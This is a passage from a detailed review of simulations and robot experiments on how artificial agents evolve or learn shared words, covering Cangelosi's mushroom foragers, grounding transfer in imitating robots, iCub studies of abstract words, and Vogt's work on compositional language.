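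These experiments confirm that agents without bodies can agree on a name, as the minimal naming game had already suggested. Repeated games in pairs can be enough, even if no agent knows about the population or tries to bring about general agreement. But in the experiments by Ashery and colleagues, the letters did not name anything. Two agents succeeded by producing the same letter, and they had no object to detect, categorise or point to. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how a group chooses between forms, but little about how its members come to share grounded meanings.

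*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the earlier work by having agents name things in images. All the populations reached at least 95% on the paper's measure of agreement, but those with more agents or more things to name took longer. Two agents with three things to name needed about 16 rounds. The total number of words rose well above its final level, then fell as the agents dropped competing words, much as in the simpler models.

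## Foraging agents that evolve words in Cangelosi's simulations

In Cangelosi's simulations, a forager could use a word to judge whether a distant mushroom was worth walking to, whereas the agents in Vogt's and Steels's experiments had no use for their words outside the language game. The foragers were small neural networks that moved around a grid and got no reward for communicating. In the earliest version, they couldn't learn during their lives, so any shared words had to evolve.

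### The mushroom world

Cangelosi and Parisi (1998), in *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks*, put each forager on a 20-by-20 grid with ten edible mushrooms and ten poisonous ones, or toadstools. The forager ate a mushroom by stepping on its cell. An edible mushroom added 10 units of energy, and a toadstool took away 11. Each forager lived for 750 time steps, with a new set of mushrooms every 50.

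Each mushroom's appearance was a string of ten bits. Edible mushrooms were 1111100000 with one bit changed, and toadstools were 0000011111 with one bit changed. The two kinds always differed in at least eight bits, so they were easy to tell apart. But a forager could see these bits only if the mushroom was in one of the eight cells around it. From further away, it could sense only the direction of the nearest mushroom.

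| Part of the network | Units | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | Direction of the nearest mushroom |
| Input | 10 | Its appearance, or all zeros if it is too far away |
| Input | 3 | Signal from another forager |
| Hidden layer | 5 | Connects the inputs to the outputs |
| Output | 2 | Movement: step forward, turn left, turn right or stay |
| Output | 3 | Signal to another forager |

Three binary units allow eight different signals. The foragers began with no agreement about what any of them meant.

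The foragers evolved through a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure that imitates natural selection. It started with 100 networks whose connections had random strengths, or *weights*. At the end of each generation, the 20 foragers with the most energy produced five offspring each. Each offspring inherited its parent's weights, but the program changed a random tenth of them by up to 1 in either direction. Cangelosi and Parisi ran the algorithm for 1,000 generations.

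### Foraging with and without a language

Cangelosi and Parisi compared three populations. The first had no language. The second had a language they supplied, in which a forager's signal inputs were set to 100 when the nearest mushroom was edible and 010 when it was poisonous. In the third, the signals came from other foragers. At every time step, the program picked another member of the population at random, gave it a close view of the mushroom, and passed the signal it produced to the forager.

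The foragers without a language ended with an average of just over 150 units of energy, while both populations with a language averaged more than 250. The evolved language took a less regular course than the supplied one but was equally useful by the end. A good forager ate about 28 edible mushrooms and one toadstool in its life, for a total of 269 units.

In one of the five runs, most foragers came to use 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for toadstools. The other runs also produced two main signals, but a different pair each time. The choice of signal was arbitrary, as it was with the words of Vogt's robots.

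### Why the foragers gave useful signals

Foragers that responded correctly to good signals got more food, so it is easy to see why listening evolved. Speaking is harder to explain because the speaker gained nothing. Only the top 20 foragers could reproduce, so a speaker might even lose its place to one it had helped. A related difficulty is how signalling begins. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) points out that useful signals and useful responses depend on each other, so both have to appear by chance at the same time.

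Cangelosi and Parisi argued that good signals were a by-product of good foraging. To eat well, a network has to respond one way to all edible mushrooms and another way to all toadstools. Its hidden units therefore come to have similar activity for mushrooms of the same kind and different activity for edible mushrooms and toadstools. The signal outputs depend on the same hidden units, so they also tend to differ between the two kinds, even when no other network receives the signals.

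Cangelosi and Parisi tested this explanation by looking at the signals in a population without a language, where the program had ignored them. Around generation 450, the signals suddenly became more consistent, just as the foragers became better at finding food. This supports the explanation, although they showed it for only one population. Around generation 950, the signals got worse for a while without any fall in energy, and they attributed this to random drift.

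The shared hidden layer can explain why one forager uses its signals consistently, but not why the whole population uses the same ones. Parisi returned to this problem with Marco Mirolli in *How can we explain the emergence of a language* (Mirolli and Parisi, 2005), which suggested that the foragers agreed because they had become genetically similar. A rough calculation shows how closely related they were. Each forager had four siblings among the other 99, so even with random selection, two foragers would have had a common ancestor about 25 generations back on average. By generation 1,000, each weight had changed about 100 times, and two foragers would have shared all but the last two or three of those changes.

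Mirolli and Parisi also found that evolved signals could be much less stable. They put each forager at one end of a corridor of 11 cells and a mushroom in the last cell, where the forager could see it only from the cell before. A forager gained 30 units for eating an edible mushroom, and lost 5 for eating a toadstool and 1 for every step. Without signals, the best strategy was to walk up and look every time, which gave 55% of the maximum score. With reliable signals, a forager could skip the walk when the mushroom was a toadstool.

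The signals improved until foragers began to rely on them, and then their quality collapsed. Foragers that gave misleading signals lost nothing and still benefited from the others' good signals, so they spread. Once the signals had become useless, foragers evolved to ignore them, and the cycle began again. The average score stayed at around 65% of the maximum.

Each of three changes made the language more stable:

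- In some simulations, the speaker was sometimes the listener's full sibling. A one in ten chance of this worked nearly as well as having a sibling speak every time.
- In another, foragers learned both foraging and signalling from their parents. Those that learned too little to signal well also foraged badly.
- In the last, the speaker gave its signal only once, and the listener had to repeat it to itself on the way to the mushroom. A forager with bad signals then misled itself as well.

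Mirolli (2010), in *Producer biases and kin selection in the evolution of communication*, explains separately how useful signals begin and how they last. They can begin from an existing tendency to produce them, and they can last when relatives communicate with each other.

It is still unclear why the 1998 foragers did not need this kind of help. Mirolli and Parisi suspected that the 1998 foragers had become more alike than those in the corridor, which would have left fewer cheats for selection to favour, but they had only preliminary results to support this. Mutations were a hundred times rarer in the corridor, which by itself should have made the foragers there more alike. The explanation must therefore depend on other differences, such as how the program chose parents.

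### Two-word names learned from parents

In a later simulation, foragers learned words during their lives. Cangelosi (2001), in *Evolution of Communication and Language Using Signals, Symbols, and Words*, used 80 foragers and a grid of 100 by 100 cells with 1,200 mushrooms. Edible mushrooms and toadstools each came in small, medium and large sizes. A forager gained a point for collecting an edible mushroom and identifying its size, and lost a point for collecting any toadstool.

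For the first 300 generations, the foragers could see the mushrooms but had no language. Nine of ten populations learned to forage well, and Cangelosi continued each of those nine twice with communication, using different random starting words. Each of these 18 runs lasted another 100 generations.

In these runs, the 20 best foragers of each generation stayed on as speakers and teachers for their 80 children. The parent saw a mushroom and produced two words. The child saw the mushroom's features only 10% of the time, so it usually had to decide what to do from the words alone. The child also practised naming mushrooms, and the program adjusted the child's weights to bring its words closer to the parent's, with some random error so that the language could change. Children did not inherit what their parents had learned, so each generation had to learn the words again.

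Each network had eight word units, in one group of two and another of six. The most active unit in each group supplied a word, so every mushroom got a two-word name. Cangelosi (1999), in *Modeling the evolution of communication*, an earlier account in which the mushrooms differed in colour instead of size, gives the number of runs that produced each type of language:

| Type of language | Good | Imperfect |
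|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two words carries information | 1 | 1 |
| Both words carry information, but without a verb-noun pattern | 3 | 2 |
| One word for the action and one for the mushroom | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 7 |

In the languages with a verb-noun pattern, one word from the group of two was used for every edible mushroom and the other for every toadstool. Cangelosi translates them as "approach" and "avoid". A second word identified the type of mushroom. In most of the imperfect languages, the only error was that two types of edible mushroom had the same name.

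Good languages needed only four names for the six types of mushroom, because foragers had to distinguish the three edible types but could treat all toadstools alike. Cangelosi argued that he might have missed this if he had given the foragers a ready-made list of six meanings. Vogt's robots had to tell all four lamps apart because any of them could be the topic, even though the robots acted the same way toward each lamp.

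The words also worked well as a substitute for seeing the mushrooms. Within 30 generations, the foragers did as well on average as they had at generation 300, when they could always see the features. By generation 400, the best forager's score had risen from 91 to 99. Cangelosi suggested that two clear words might be easier for a network to process than 18 bits of features, most of which were random.

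The separate groups of word units made two-word names inevitable but did not guarantee a verb-noun pattern. If the two words in the group of two were assigned to the four categories at random, they would separate edible mushrooms from toadstools in only 2 of the 16 possible assignments. They did so in 7 of the 11 good languages. The foragers' existing behaviour probably favoured this division, since approaching and avoiding are their most different actions.

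Cangelosi also tested whether networks could extend the pattern to new names. He taught them names for two edible mushrooms and two toadstools, and then which verb went with each. He then taught them names for a third edible mushroom and a third toadstool, without the verbs. Networks from seven of ten populations produced the right verb for both. Random choices would have been right for both a quarter of the time. Cangelosi took this as evidence that the networks had learned a relationship between words. But a network might have chosen the right verb because it already represented all edible mushrooms in a similar way.

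### Toil and theft

Most people learned from someone else that some mushrooms are deadly. Cangelosi and Harnad (2002), in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, suggested that language gave our ancestors an advantage by letting them learn such things without trial and error. They call learning a category through experience and feedback *toil*, and learning it from other people's words *theft*, although the person who shares the knowledge usually loses nothing.

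In one of Cangelosi's simulations, two of the mushrooms' five visible features determined what foragers had to do. They had to eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom had both features, they had to eat it, mark its location and return there later. Each action had its own call: EAT, MARK or RETURN.

A population of 100 foragers evolved for 200 generations to find mushrooms, and each forager learned during its life to eat and mark them. It learned by toil, using the mushrooms' features and feedback on its actions and calls. Cangelosi and Harnad then added a second stage of life, as long as the first, in which foragers learned when to return. In this stage, *toilers* saw the features but heard no calls, while *thieves* heard another forager's calls instead of seeing the features.

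After ten generations, the best thieves correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, and the best toilers to 44.1. Cangelosi and Harnad also ran ten simulations in which half the population were thieves and half were toilers. The thieves took over completely in fewer than ten generations. The two groups competed for the 20 places as parents but not for mushrooms, since each forager searched its own world.

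The thieves' advantage probably came from simpler information. A mushroom with spots and a dark stalk could appear in eight versions because of three irrelevant features, but the calls for it were always the same, so the caller had in effect filtered those features out.

However, the thieves received the same corrective feedback as the toilers, so the experiment compared learning from calls with learning from features. It did not test whether a forager could acquire a category just by being told about it. To learn that way, a thief would have to understand a description such as "return to any mushroom that you would both eat and mark", which is closer to Cangelosi's later work on defining new words through old ones.

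Theft also depends on toil, because a call is useful to a thief only if the caller can recognise the mushroom, which the callers had learned to do from its features. If all foragers had learned only from each other's calls, they would have been like Harnad's dictionary user, going from one symbol to another without connecting any of them to a mushroom. Cangelosi and Harnad compare this dependence to a currency's need for something like gold behind it.

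In a note, Cangelosi and Harnad describe unpublished student simulations by Emma Smith and Gianni Valenti in which mushrooms were scarce and a caller risked losing its mushroom to a thief. Toil beat theft under these conditions, and the foragers stopped calling. Harnad's earlier claim, in *From sensorimotor praxis and pantomime to symbolic representations* (2000), that theft "always beats" toil as long as the most basic categories come from toil is therefore too strong. Calling only to relatives worked better than calling to everyone, which fits Mirolli and Parisi's results. In the main simulation, food was plentiful and the foragers called automatically, so they lost little by helping others.

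Cangelosi and Harnad also found that learning changed the networks' internal representations of the mushrooms. The distance between the hidden-unit patterns for mushrooms to eat and mushrooms to return to was 1.01 before foragers learned to return, 1.10 after they learned by toil and 1.25 after they learned by theft. They connect this with the idea that language influences how people see the world. But the thieves' patterns were responses to calls, while the toilers' were responses to features, so the thieves' larger distance may come from the input rather than from a change in how they would see a mushroom.

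### Simulated arms that learn by touch

The foragers received each mushroom's features as a ready-made list of bits. Marocco, Cangelosi and Nolfi (2003), in *The Role of Social and Cognitive Factors in the Emergence of Communication*, replaced this list with physical exploration. Each agent was a simulated three-segment arm that could sense its joint positions and whether it was touching something, but could not see. It had to keep touching a sphere and avoid touching a cube. Without help, it could identify the object only by touching it.

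In each generation, 80 agents received scores for how well they handled the objects, and the best 20 produced four offspring each. Agents from the previous generation acted as speakers. A speaker first explored the object, and the listener received the signal the speaker produced at the end. The only possible signals were 01 and 10, and speakers gained nothing from using them well.

Marocco and colleagues varied who spoke and when signalling began. They counted a language as successful if at least half the agents in the final generation used different signals for the two objects.

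| Speaker | Signals from the start | Signals from generation 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's parent | 5 of 10 populations | 7 of 10 |
| Anyone from the previous generation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The signals helped when they became established. In one example, an agent without a signal touched the cube and then drew back. When it received its parent's signal for a cube, 10, it never touched the cube. In ten populations, agents began signalling at generation 50 and listened to their parents. The seven successful populations reached an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the other three.

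Marocco and colleagues give two reasons why having parents as speakers helped. Parents share genes with their children, so signals that help the children can spread through them. A parent is also more predictable than a series of different speakers, who may use the same signal for different objects. This experiment cannot separate the two effects. In Mirolli and Parisi's corridor, though, signals became stable even when a sibling spoke only one time in ten, so a listener does not always need to hear the same speaker.

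Chance seems to have mattered too. When signalling began, the agents that handled objects best also tended to give better signals. This correlation was 0.33 in the populations that later succeeded and 0.13 in those that failed, and it disappeared after about five generations in both groups. Marocco and colleagues think the early correlation helped useful signals become established, which would fit the by-product explanation from 1998. The evidence is weak, because one group had seven populations and the other had three.

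The signal 10 could mean either "cube" or "avoid", because agents always had to avoid cubes. In *Language Emergence and Grounding in Sensorimotor Agents and Robots*, Cangelosi, Riga and colleagues (2004) describe a follow-up in which an agent might have to touch or avoid either object, so a signal could name only the action. They also report preliminary results from a different simulation meant to produce separate words for objects and actions. Only 2 of 15 populations evolved a full set of both, but the others had many correct words of one kind or the other.

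### Agreement through descent and imitation

Unlike Vogt's robots, which reached agreement by adjusting to each other from game to game, the foragers in the 1998 simulation could not change their signals. If a forager used an unusual signal for edible mushrooms, it did so for life, and the signal disappeared only when that forager's line died out or a mutation changed it. The foragers thus came to share signals through selection and common descent, rather than through lateral inhibition as Vogt's robots did.

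In the 2001 simulation, child foragers learned by adjusting their words to match their parents', but parents never adjusted theirs. Vogt and Coumans's simulation with adults and learners was similar, but in Cangelosi's simulation the best foragers became the teachers. If a poor vocabulary caused a family to forage badly, its words were less likely to reach the next generation.

In his 2006 paper, Cangelosi nevertheless presents the mushroom world as an example of social symbol grounding. He defined that process as a negotiation, which poorly describes what happened in these simulations. The simulations do fit a broader definition, since the agents developed shared words based on their own perception and action.

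Vogt's robots could revise a word within a few games, while an inherited signal can take many generations to change. Cangelosi and Parisi said that their foragers' language was closer to animal communication than to human language. But the foragers' words affected how well they ate, and some philosophers think a word can mean something to an agent only if it has this kind of function.

### How much the experimenters built in

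The simulations were designed to make words useful. In the 1998 version, a forager could not recognise a mushroom from a distance, but another forager always had a perfect view of it and always sent a signal, which arrived through inputs reserved for signals. In the 2001 version, Cangelosi hid the mushrooms' features 90% of the time, partly because this made a good language more likely to evolve. The simulated arms had exactly as many signals as there were objects.

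Mirolli and Parisi observe that most models of this kind include something to ensure that communication emerges, such as a direct reward for successful communication. Cangelosi's simulations did not reward speakers, and they often failed. Seven of the 18 two-word languages were imperfect, and no population of arms kept a shared language when anyone could speak. The design therefore made words useful but did not guarantee a shared language. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the one between parents and other speakers, are still informative because the channel was the same in both conditions. But the simulations cannot explain how agents come to have a channel for signals.

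Nolfi (2005), in *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, describes an experiment in which Quinn evolved robots that had to move around while staying close together. The robots had sensors for detecting nearby objects but no separate means of sending signals. In one case, two robots began by turning on the spot. The first to face the other moved towards it and then rocked back and forth to stay close. When the second robot sensed this, it reversed and took the lead, and the first followed. The rocking had developed from movements that originally served to avoid collisions.

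Quinn's robots show that a signal can evolve without a channel designed for it. But both robots gained from staying together, so the signaller benefited from cooperating, unlike Cangelosi's speakers. The signal, a rocking movement, determined which robot would lead and did not refer to anything in their surroundings.

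## Naming actions and building new words from old ones

Harnad thought that someone who could recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a definition. None of Cangelosi's foragers learned a word this way, since even the thieves received corrective feedback on their actions. Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, tested this kind of learning with a simulated robot. The robot first learned the names of simple movements by imitating another robot, and then learned more names from descriptions alone. They call the second step *grounding transfer*, because the new word gets its meaning from words the robot has already connected to its own movements.

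Riga, Cangelosi and Greco had already done something similar with neural networks that had no bodies. In *Symbol Grounding Transfer with Hybrid Self-Organizing/Supervised Neural Networks*, they started with names for the properties of objects and transferred the grounding of those names to names for whole objects. A robot that learns words for actions can also perform the action that a new word names.

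### A demonstrator and an imitator

Both robots existed only in a physics simulation. Each had a head, a torso on a four-wheeled base, and two arms, each with a shoulder, an upper arm and a forearm. Cangelosi and Riga programmed one robot, the demonstrator, by hand, setting the force on each joint at every time step. A neural network controlled the other, the imitator.

The network had 26 input units, one for each possible word, although it learned only 16 words. Its eight output units set the forces on the arms and wheels. Eight hidden units, arranged in four pairs, connected the inputs to the outputs. One pair drove the left upper arm and forearm, one drove the same parts on the right, one drove the shoulders, and one drove the wheels. The network received only the word, with no camera images or information about the robot's posture, so a given word should always have produced the same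 forces once training was over.

To learn a basic action, the imitator copied the demonstrator for 100 time steps while receiving the action's name. At each step, the program used a formula to compare the two robots' joint angles and estimate the forces that would bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator's posture. It then adjusted the network's weights to move its outputs towards those estimates, using *backpropagation*, a standard method that works backwards from the error in the outputs. The imitator read the demonstrator's joint angles straight from the simulation, whereas a real robot would have to work them out from what it saw.

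Training had three stages. A name such as CLOSE LEFT ARM counts as one word, with its own input unit.

| Stage | Words | Source of the meaning | Rounds of training | Final posture error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | CLOSE, OPEN and LIFT for each arm; MOVE FORWARD, MOVE BACKWARD | Imitation | 50 | 0.08 |
| First higher level | GRAB, PUSH LEFT, PUSH RIGHT, OPEN ARMS, ARMS UP | Two basic words | 100 | 0.05 |
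| Second higher level | CARRY, PULL, CHEER | One basic word and one from the first higher level | 150 | 0.09 |

The *final posture error* is the root mean square difference between the two robots' joint angles at the end of an action. Cangelosi and Riga give no unit, but if the angles are in radians, the errors are about 3 to 5 degrees. They trained ten networks with different starting weights, and all ten learned every word.

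### How a definition becomes a movement

The imitator learned GRAB from the description "GRAB is CLOSE LEFT ARM and CLOSE RIGHT ARM". A parser removed "is" and "and", which left the new word and the two words that defined it. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The network received CLOSE LEFT ARM, and the program stored the forces it produced without applying them to the arms.
2. The network received GRAB, and the program corrected its output towards the stored forces 100 times.
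3. The network received CLOSE RIGHT ARM, and the program stored those forces instead.
4. The network received GRAB again, and the program corrected its output towards the new forces.

The demonstrator never showed the imitator how to grab. After training, though, the imitator responded to GRAB by closing both arms on the object in front of it. It could then learn CARRY from "GRAB and MOVE FORWARD", and responded to CARRY by holding the object and driving forwards. When given PULL, it pressed its arms against the object and dragged it backwards.

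GRAB gets its meaning from the old words through the hidden units. By the end of the first stage, CLOSE LEFT ARM produces a pattern of activity in these units that closes the left arm. GRAB is connected to the same units, but at first the connections have random strengths. The corrections change these strengths until GRAB activates the left-arm pair much as CLOSE LEFT ARM does, and the right-arm pair much as CLOSE RIGHT ARM does. Separate pairs make this easier because the two patterns can occur together without interfering with each other. The imitator also kept practising the basic words during the second stage, which helped protect them from changes made for the new ones.

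Cangelosi and Riga did not measure the hidden units' activity in this experiment and relied on an earlier simulation for this part of the explanation. Stramandinoli (2014), in *Towards the Grounding of Abstract Categories in Cognitive Robots*, later found more direct support in related models, where learning a higher-order word reactivated internal patterns similar to those of the basic words it was built from.

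Cangelosi and Riga also measured the imitator's average error over all 100 time steps. It was higher than the error in the final posture, and the difference grew with each level of definition. The training procedure may explain this. Suppose CLOSE LEFT ARM produces a force of 0.8 in the left arm and none in the right, while CLOSE RIGHT ARM does the opposite. If the program corrects all eight outputs each time, GRAB's target for the left arm alternates between 0.8 and 0, and the output will settle near 0.4. For CARRY, which averages GRAB with a word that produces no force in the arms, the output will settle near 0.2. The arms would then close more slowly with each level, but could still end up in the right place once the object or a joint's limit stopped them.

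The experiment shows that a network can learn a new movement without seeing it or receiving feedback on it. But the imitator didn't understand the description as a sentence. The program already specified which word was new and what to do with the other two. It also made 20,000 corrections to teach GRAB in the second stage, whereas a person may need to hear a definition only once. The network merged the two actions into one set of forces, so it couldn't perform one after the other. And since it had no input for objects, it would have made the same "grabbing" movement with nothing in front of it.

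### Words for what an object does

GRAB and CARRY name what the robot does, but words such as "roll" and "slide" can also describe what an object does. In 2010, Cangelosi's group investigated how a robot could learn labels for such object movements, using a simulation of the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. The simulated robot swung its right arm from the shoulder towards an object on a desk, while its head turned automatically to follow the object.

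Every half second, the robot's network received five numbers: the angle of the shoulder, two angles of the neck, whether the hand was touching anything, and how round the object looked. Three more units represented labels. The researchers assigned one label to each object:

| Object | Roundness | What happened when the hand reached it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.87 | It rolled away | 1 |
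| Box | 0.71 | It slid along with the hand | 2 |
| Upright cylinder, attached to the desk | 0.43 | It stopped the arm | 3 |

They recorded 15 seconds of contact with each object and trained ten recurrent networks, which retain traces of earlier inputs, to predict their next input, including the label. Each network started with different weights. All ten later produced the right labels when the robot pushed the objects without receiving any label. The networks did slightly worse when the researchers moved the objects by up to 10 centimetres or changed their size by up to 20%.

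But the labels could have meant "sphere", "box" and "cylinder", or something like "rolls", "slides" and "stays put". The researchers tested this by changing how the objects behaved. When they laid a loose cylinder on the desk so that it rolled when the robot pushed it, the network gave it the sphere's label. When they turned the same cylinder by 90 degrees, it slid, and the network gave it the box's label. A box attached to the desk got the fixed cylinder's label. In each case the roundness reading was still that of a cylinder or a box, so the labels depended on what the object did.

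The label could also change during a single push. With the ordinary sphere, the network began with label 1, probably because of the roundness reading. The network switched to label 2, as if the object were a box, when the hand made contact, and returned to label 1 once the sphere had rolled away.

The design encouraged this result, since roundness was set to zero in half of the training sequences and the network had to learn to do the task without it. The tests with altered objects also used only the best of the ten networks. The results are still useful for understanding grounding. The researchers had paired each label with one object, but the network connected the label to something they had not named, and they needed new cases to find out what that was.

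### Towards more abstract words

Nobody can point to accepting as they can point to a ball. Grounding transfer may make it possible to learn such words by defining them through actions. Stramandinoli, Cangelosi and Marocco tried this in *Towards the Grounding of Abstract Words* (2011) with eight basic words: PUSH, PULL, GRASP, RELEASE, STOP, SMILE, FROWN and NEUTRAL. They defined KEEP as GRASP and STOP, and ACCEPT as KEEP, SMILE and STOP. The network learned these and four other higher-order words, including REJECT, with very small errors.

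It had less to learn than the imitator. Its outputs selected actions that the iCub's software could already perform, so even for a basic word such as PUSH, it learned only which action to select. It also had no input for objects, so it could not decide whether to accept one. Stramandinoli and colleagues describe the words as "semi-abstract", which is fair because the definition does not cover uses such as accepting an apology, which someone can do without holding anything or smiling.

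A word such as "receive" also needs its parts in the right order, because a robot has to reach out before it can grasp something and pull it back. Cangelosi and Stramandinoli (2018), in *A Review of Abstract Concept Learning in Embodied Agents and Robots*, describe a follow-up from 2012 that used a recurrent network to handle such sequences. The robot learned RECEIVE as PUSH, GRASP and PULL, and ACCEPT as RECEIVE and SMILE. The experimenters had defined ACCEPT differently the year before, and the robot had no way to prefer either definition, since the word meant whatever they said it meant.

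A later experiment dealt with "use" and "make", whose meaning depends on the words that follow them. Using a knife involves a different movement from using a brush. The iCub first learned to recognise tools and to perform actions such as cutting, which it built from repeated pushes and pulls. It then learned commands that named an action and a tool, such as "cut with knife". Finally, it learned commands such as "use knife" and responded with the movement that suited the tool.

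The experimenters also gave the robot commands that did not match the tool in front of it, and it performed the action that went with the tool. This suggests that the tool influenced the movement more than the words did. Since each tool went with a particular action, the robot could often have chosen correctly without knowing what the word "use" added. A harder test would be a tool with several uses, or a new tool whose use the robot had to work out.

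Cangelosi and Stramandinoli classify number words as abstract too, and report two experiments in which gestures helped robots learn them. In one, a robot counted objects more accurately when it saw a hand point to each in turn. A hand that only swung in time with the counting did not help the robot use what it saw, and the robot counted the swings instead. In the other, robots learned the number words faster if they moved their fingers at the same time. Their networks also came to represent "one" as closer to "two" than to higher numbers, which did not happen in robots that had only heard the words.

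The vocabularies are small, and every abstract word in them is still closely tied to a movement. Cangelosi and Stramandinoli say that the field is in its "infancy" and still far from grounding "use a plan" and "freedom".

### The vocabulary the learner cannot change

In all these experiments, the vocabulary was fixed before the robot began. The demonstrator in the 2006 study had no network and no memory for words, so it could not adopt a word from the imitator or drop one that caused confusion. Only the imitator changed in response to its mistakes, so it could learn a lexicon but not negotiate one with the demonstrator.

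A child learning its family's language is in a similar position, and Cangelosi counts this as a form of social symbol grounding. But a fixed teacher removes most of the difficulties Vogt's robots faced. The teacher and imitator cannot end up with rival words for the same action, or use one word for different actions without either of them noticing. The definitions also come from outside, since the imitator did not discover that grabbing and moving forwards would make a useful combination and had no reason to name it.

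### Combinations that develop through games

In Vogt's simulations from the same period, the agents started without a vocabulary. *The emergence of compositional structures in perceptually grounded language games* (Vogt, 2005) combined the guessing game with *iterated learning*, a method in which each generation learns its language from the one before, to find out whether agents would begin to combine words. An expression is *compositional* if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts, as with "green square", and *holistic* if it has to be learned whole, as with "kick the bucket" in the sense of dying.

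The agents played in a simulated version of the Talking Heads' world, with 120 objects in 12 colours and 10 shapes. They perceived each object as four numbers, three for its colour (red, green and blue) and one for its shape. They formed their own categories through discrimination games. After a wrong guess, the hearer learned which object was correct.

Vogt (2007), in *Variation, competition and selection in the self-organisation of compositionality*, gives an example of how a combination can arise. A speaker wants to name a red square. It has the word "red" and a rule for putting a colour word before a shape word, but no word for "square", so it invents "toma" and says "redtoma". The hearer tries three things in order:

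- If it already knows "red", it takes the rest of the expression, "toma", to mean the rest of the object's description.
- Otherwise, it compares the expression with earlier ones. If it has heard "greencircle" and "greensquare" for two green objects, it can split off "green" as the part they share.
- If it finds no such overlap, it stores the whole expression for the whole object.

The rules' scores rise and fall as in the guessing game, with lateral inhibition between competing rules. To choose between expressions, an agent multiplies the scores of the rules that each one needs. A holistic expression needs one rule and a combination needs three, one for each word and one for putting them together. Three rules with scores of 0.8 give only 0.51, so the agent would choose a holistic rule with a score of 0.6 instead. But "red" and the rule for combining words can be used for many objects, so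 they have more chances to succeed and raise their scores.

### Generations and the bottleneck

The linguist Simon Kirby had found that holistic languages turn into compositional ones if children hear only part of the language (a *transmission bottleneck*). Suppose a language has four unrelated names for a red square, a green triangle, a green square and a red triangle. A child who never hears the fourth will have to invent a new one. If the first three names are instead "toma", "bulo" and "buma", the child can work out that "to" means red and "lo" means triangle, and say "tolo", so the name survives even though the child never heard it.

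Kirby gave his agents ready-made meanings. Vogt (2005), in *Meaning development versus predefined meanings in language evolution models*, tested how much this mattered. He used three adults, who only spoke, and three children, who only listened. After every 6,000 games, the children became the adults and new children arrived, for 250 generations. With a bottleneck, each generation talked about only 60 of the 120 objects. The table shows the share of expressions that agents produced or interpreted as combinations in the second and last generations.

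| What Vogt built in | Without a bottleneck | With a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| No meanings | 0.74, then 0.16 | 0.69, then 0.93 |
| Categories | 0.68, then 0.76 | 0.64, then 0.93 |
| Categories and the division into colour and shape | 0.30, then 0.35 | 0.48, then 0.91 |

With a bottleneck, all three versions ended with highly compositional languages, which confirms Kirby's result. Without a bottleneck, it mattered a lot whether meanings were built in. Agents that had to develop their own meanings started combining words almost at once, but later went back to holistic expressions.

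Vogt attributes the fast start to the number of ways in which agents could divide up an object. Besides separating colour from shape, they could use one word for the amount of red and another for everything else. He roughly estimated that two successive games had a 30% chance of a usable match in the amount of red, but only a 7.5% chance of one in the whole colour. Agents that could use any division therefore found shared parts sooner. Without a bottleneck, their most common rule separated red from everything else. With a bottleneck, the most common rule separated colour from shape, because that division was the easiest to learn reliably from half of the objects.

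The later collapse came from the way children's categories develop. A child begins with a few broad categories and attaches the adults' words to them. When it later forms narrower ones, a word may come to mean something different from what it meant to the adults. A change in the meaning of "red" affects every expression that contains the word, whereas a change in a holistic expression affects only that one. Holistic languages were therefore more stable, and the agents understood each other about as well with them as with compositional ones. In a world of 120 objects, agents can manage with a separate name for each.

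This is a good reason to be careful with models that give agents their meanings in advance. If Vogt had tested only agents with ready-made categories, he would have seen combinations remain common without a bottleneck and missed the instability.

The bottleneck was an artificial restriction, and it was unnecessary if children could speak. In *On the acquisition and evolution of compositional languages*, Vogt let any agent talk to any other. Compositional languages then developed and remained stable without a bottleneck, because children had to name objects before they had heard names for them. Vogt compares this with Nicaraguan Sign Language, in which children have been a driving force in inventing grammar.

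In Vogt's simulation of 50 agents, a single generation settled on a mixture of holistic names and several kinds of combination, which worked well enough for the agents to understand each other. When he replaced half of the population with children midway, combinations of colour and shape soon took over, though he reports only one run of each kind. He also found that very large groups could use a larger share of combinations than small ones. In seven of ten runs with 100 agents, more than 90% of expressions were combinations by the end, probably because more agents invented more words, which gave them more chance similarities to build on.

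Vogt's agents could name an object that nobody had named before, but unlike Cangelosi's imitator, they could not learn a word from a description. Vogt gave them the ability to split expressions and recombine the parts, and limited them to combinations of two, much as Cangelosi had limited his foragers by giving them two groups of word units. More recent work on iterated learning has given agents richer things to describe. In *Image, Word and Thought* (2026), agents develop a stable compositional language for images based on the seven-segment displays of digital clocks.

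## How bodies and viewpoints affect a shared lexicon

In a simulation, two agents can receive exactly the same description of an object, but two robots nearly always get different readings because their sensors differ slightly and they stand in different places. The robots can therefore disagree about what is in view and what it looks like. A robot's body also shapes its categories, since it can only categorise what its sensors and movements provide. But bodies can also help a listener work out what a word refers to, because the speaker's position and posture are clues.

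### Changing the robots and the arena

Vogt measured some of this disagreement by repeating his basic experiment under different physical conditions. He made a new recording for each condition and replayed it through the guessing game with the same slow-learning settings.

Vogt made one recording when the robots' gears had worn out and they had trouble turning, and another after fitting new gears. For a third, the robots began recording as soon as they started to turn, while they were still accelerating, which distorted the first part of the view. For a fourth, he removed one of the four lamps from every situation, and every few games he changed which lamp was missing. Finally, he reduced the difference in height between neighbouring lamps from 3.9 to 1.9 centimetres, so that each sensor picked up much more light from the wrong lamps.

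The maximum in the table is the potential understandability, averaged over the two robots. Dividing the success rate by this maximum gives a rough estimate of how often the hearer chose correctly when it had detected the topic.

| Recording | Maximum | Success | Success when the hearer had detected the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic experiment | 80% | 35.1% | 44% |
| Worn gears | 86% | 35.0% | 41% |
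| New gears | 79% | 37.9% | 48% |
| Recorded from the start of the turn | 74% | 33.1% | 45% |
| One lamp missing | 75% | 37.2% | 50% |
| Lamps closer in height | 66% | 28.1% | 43% |

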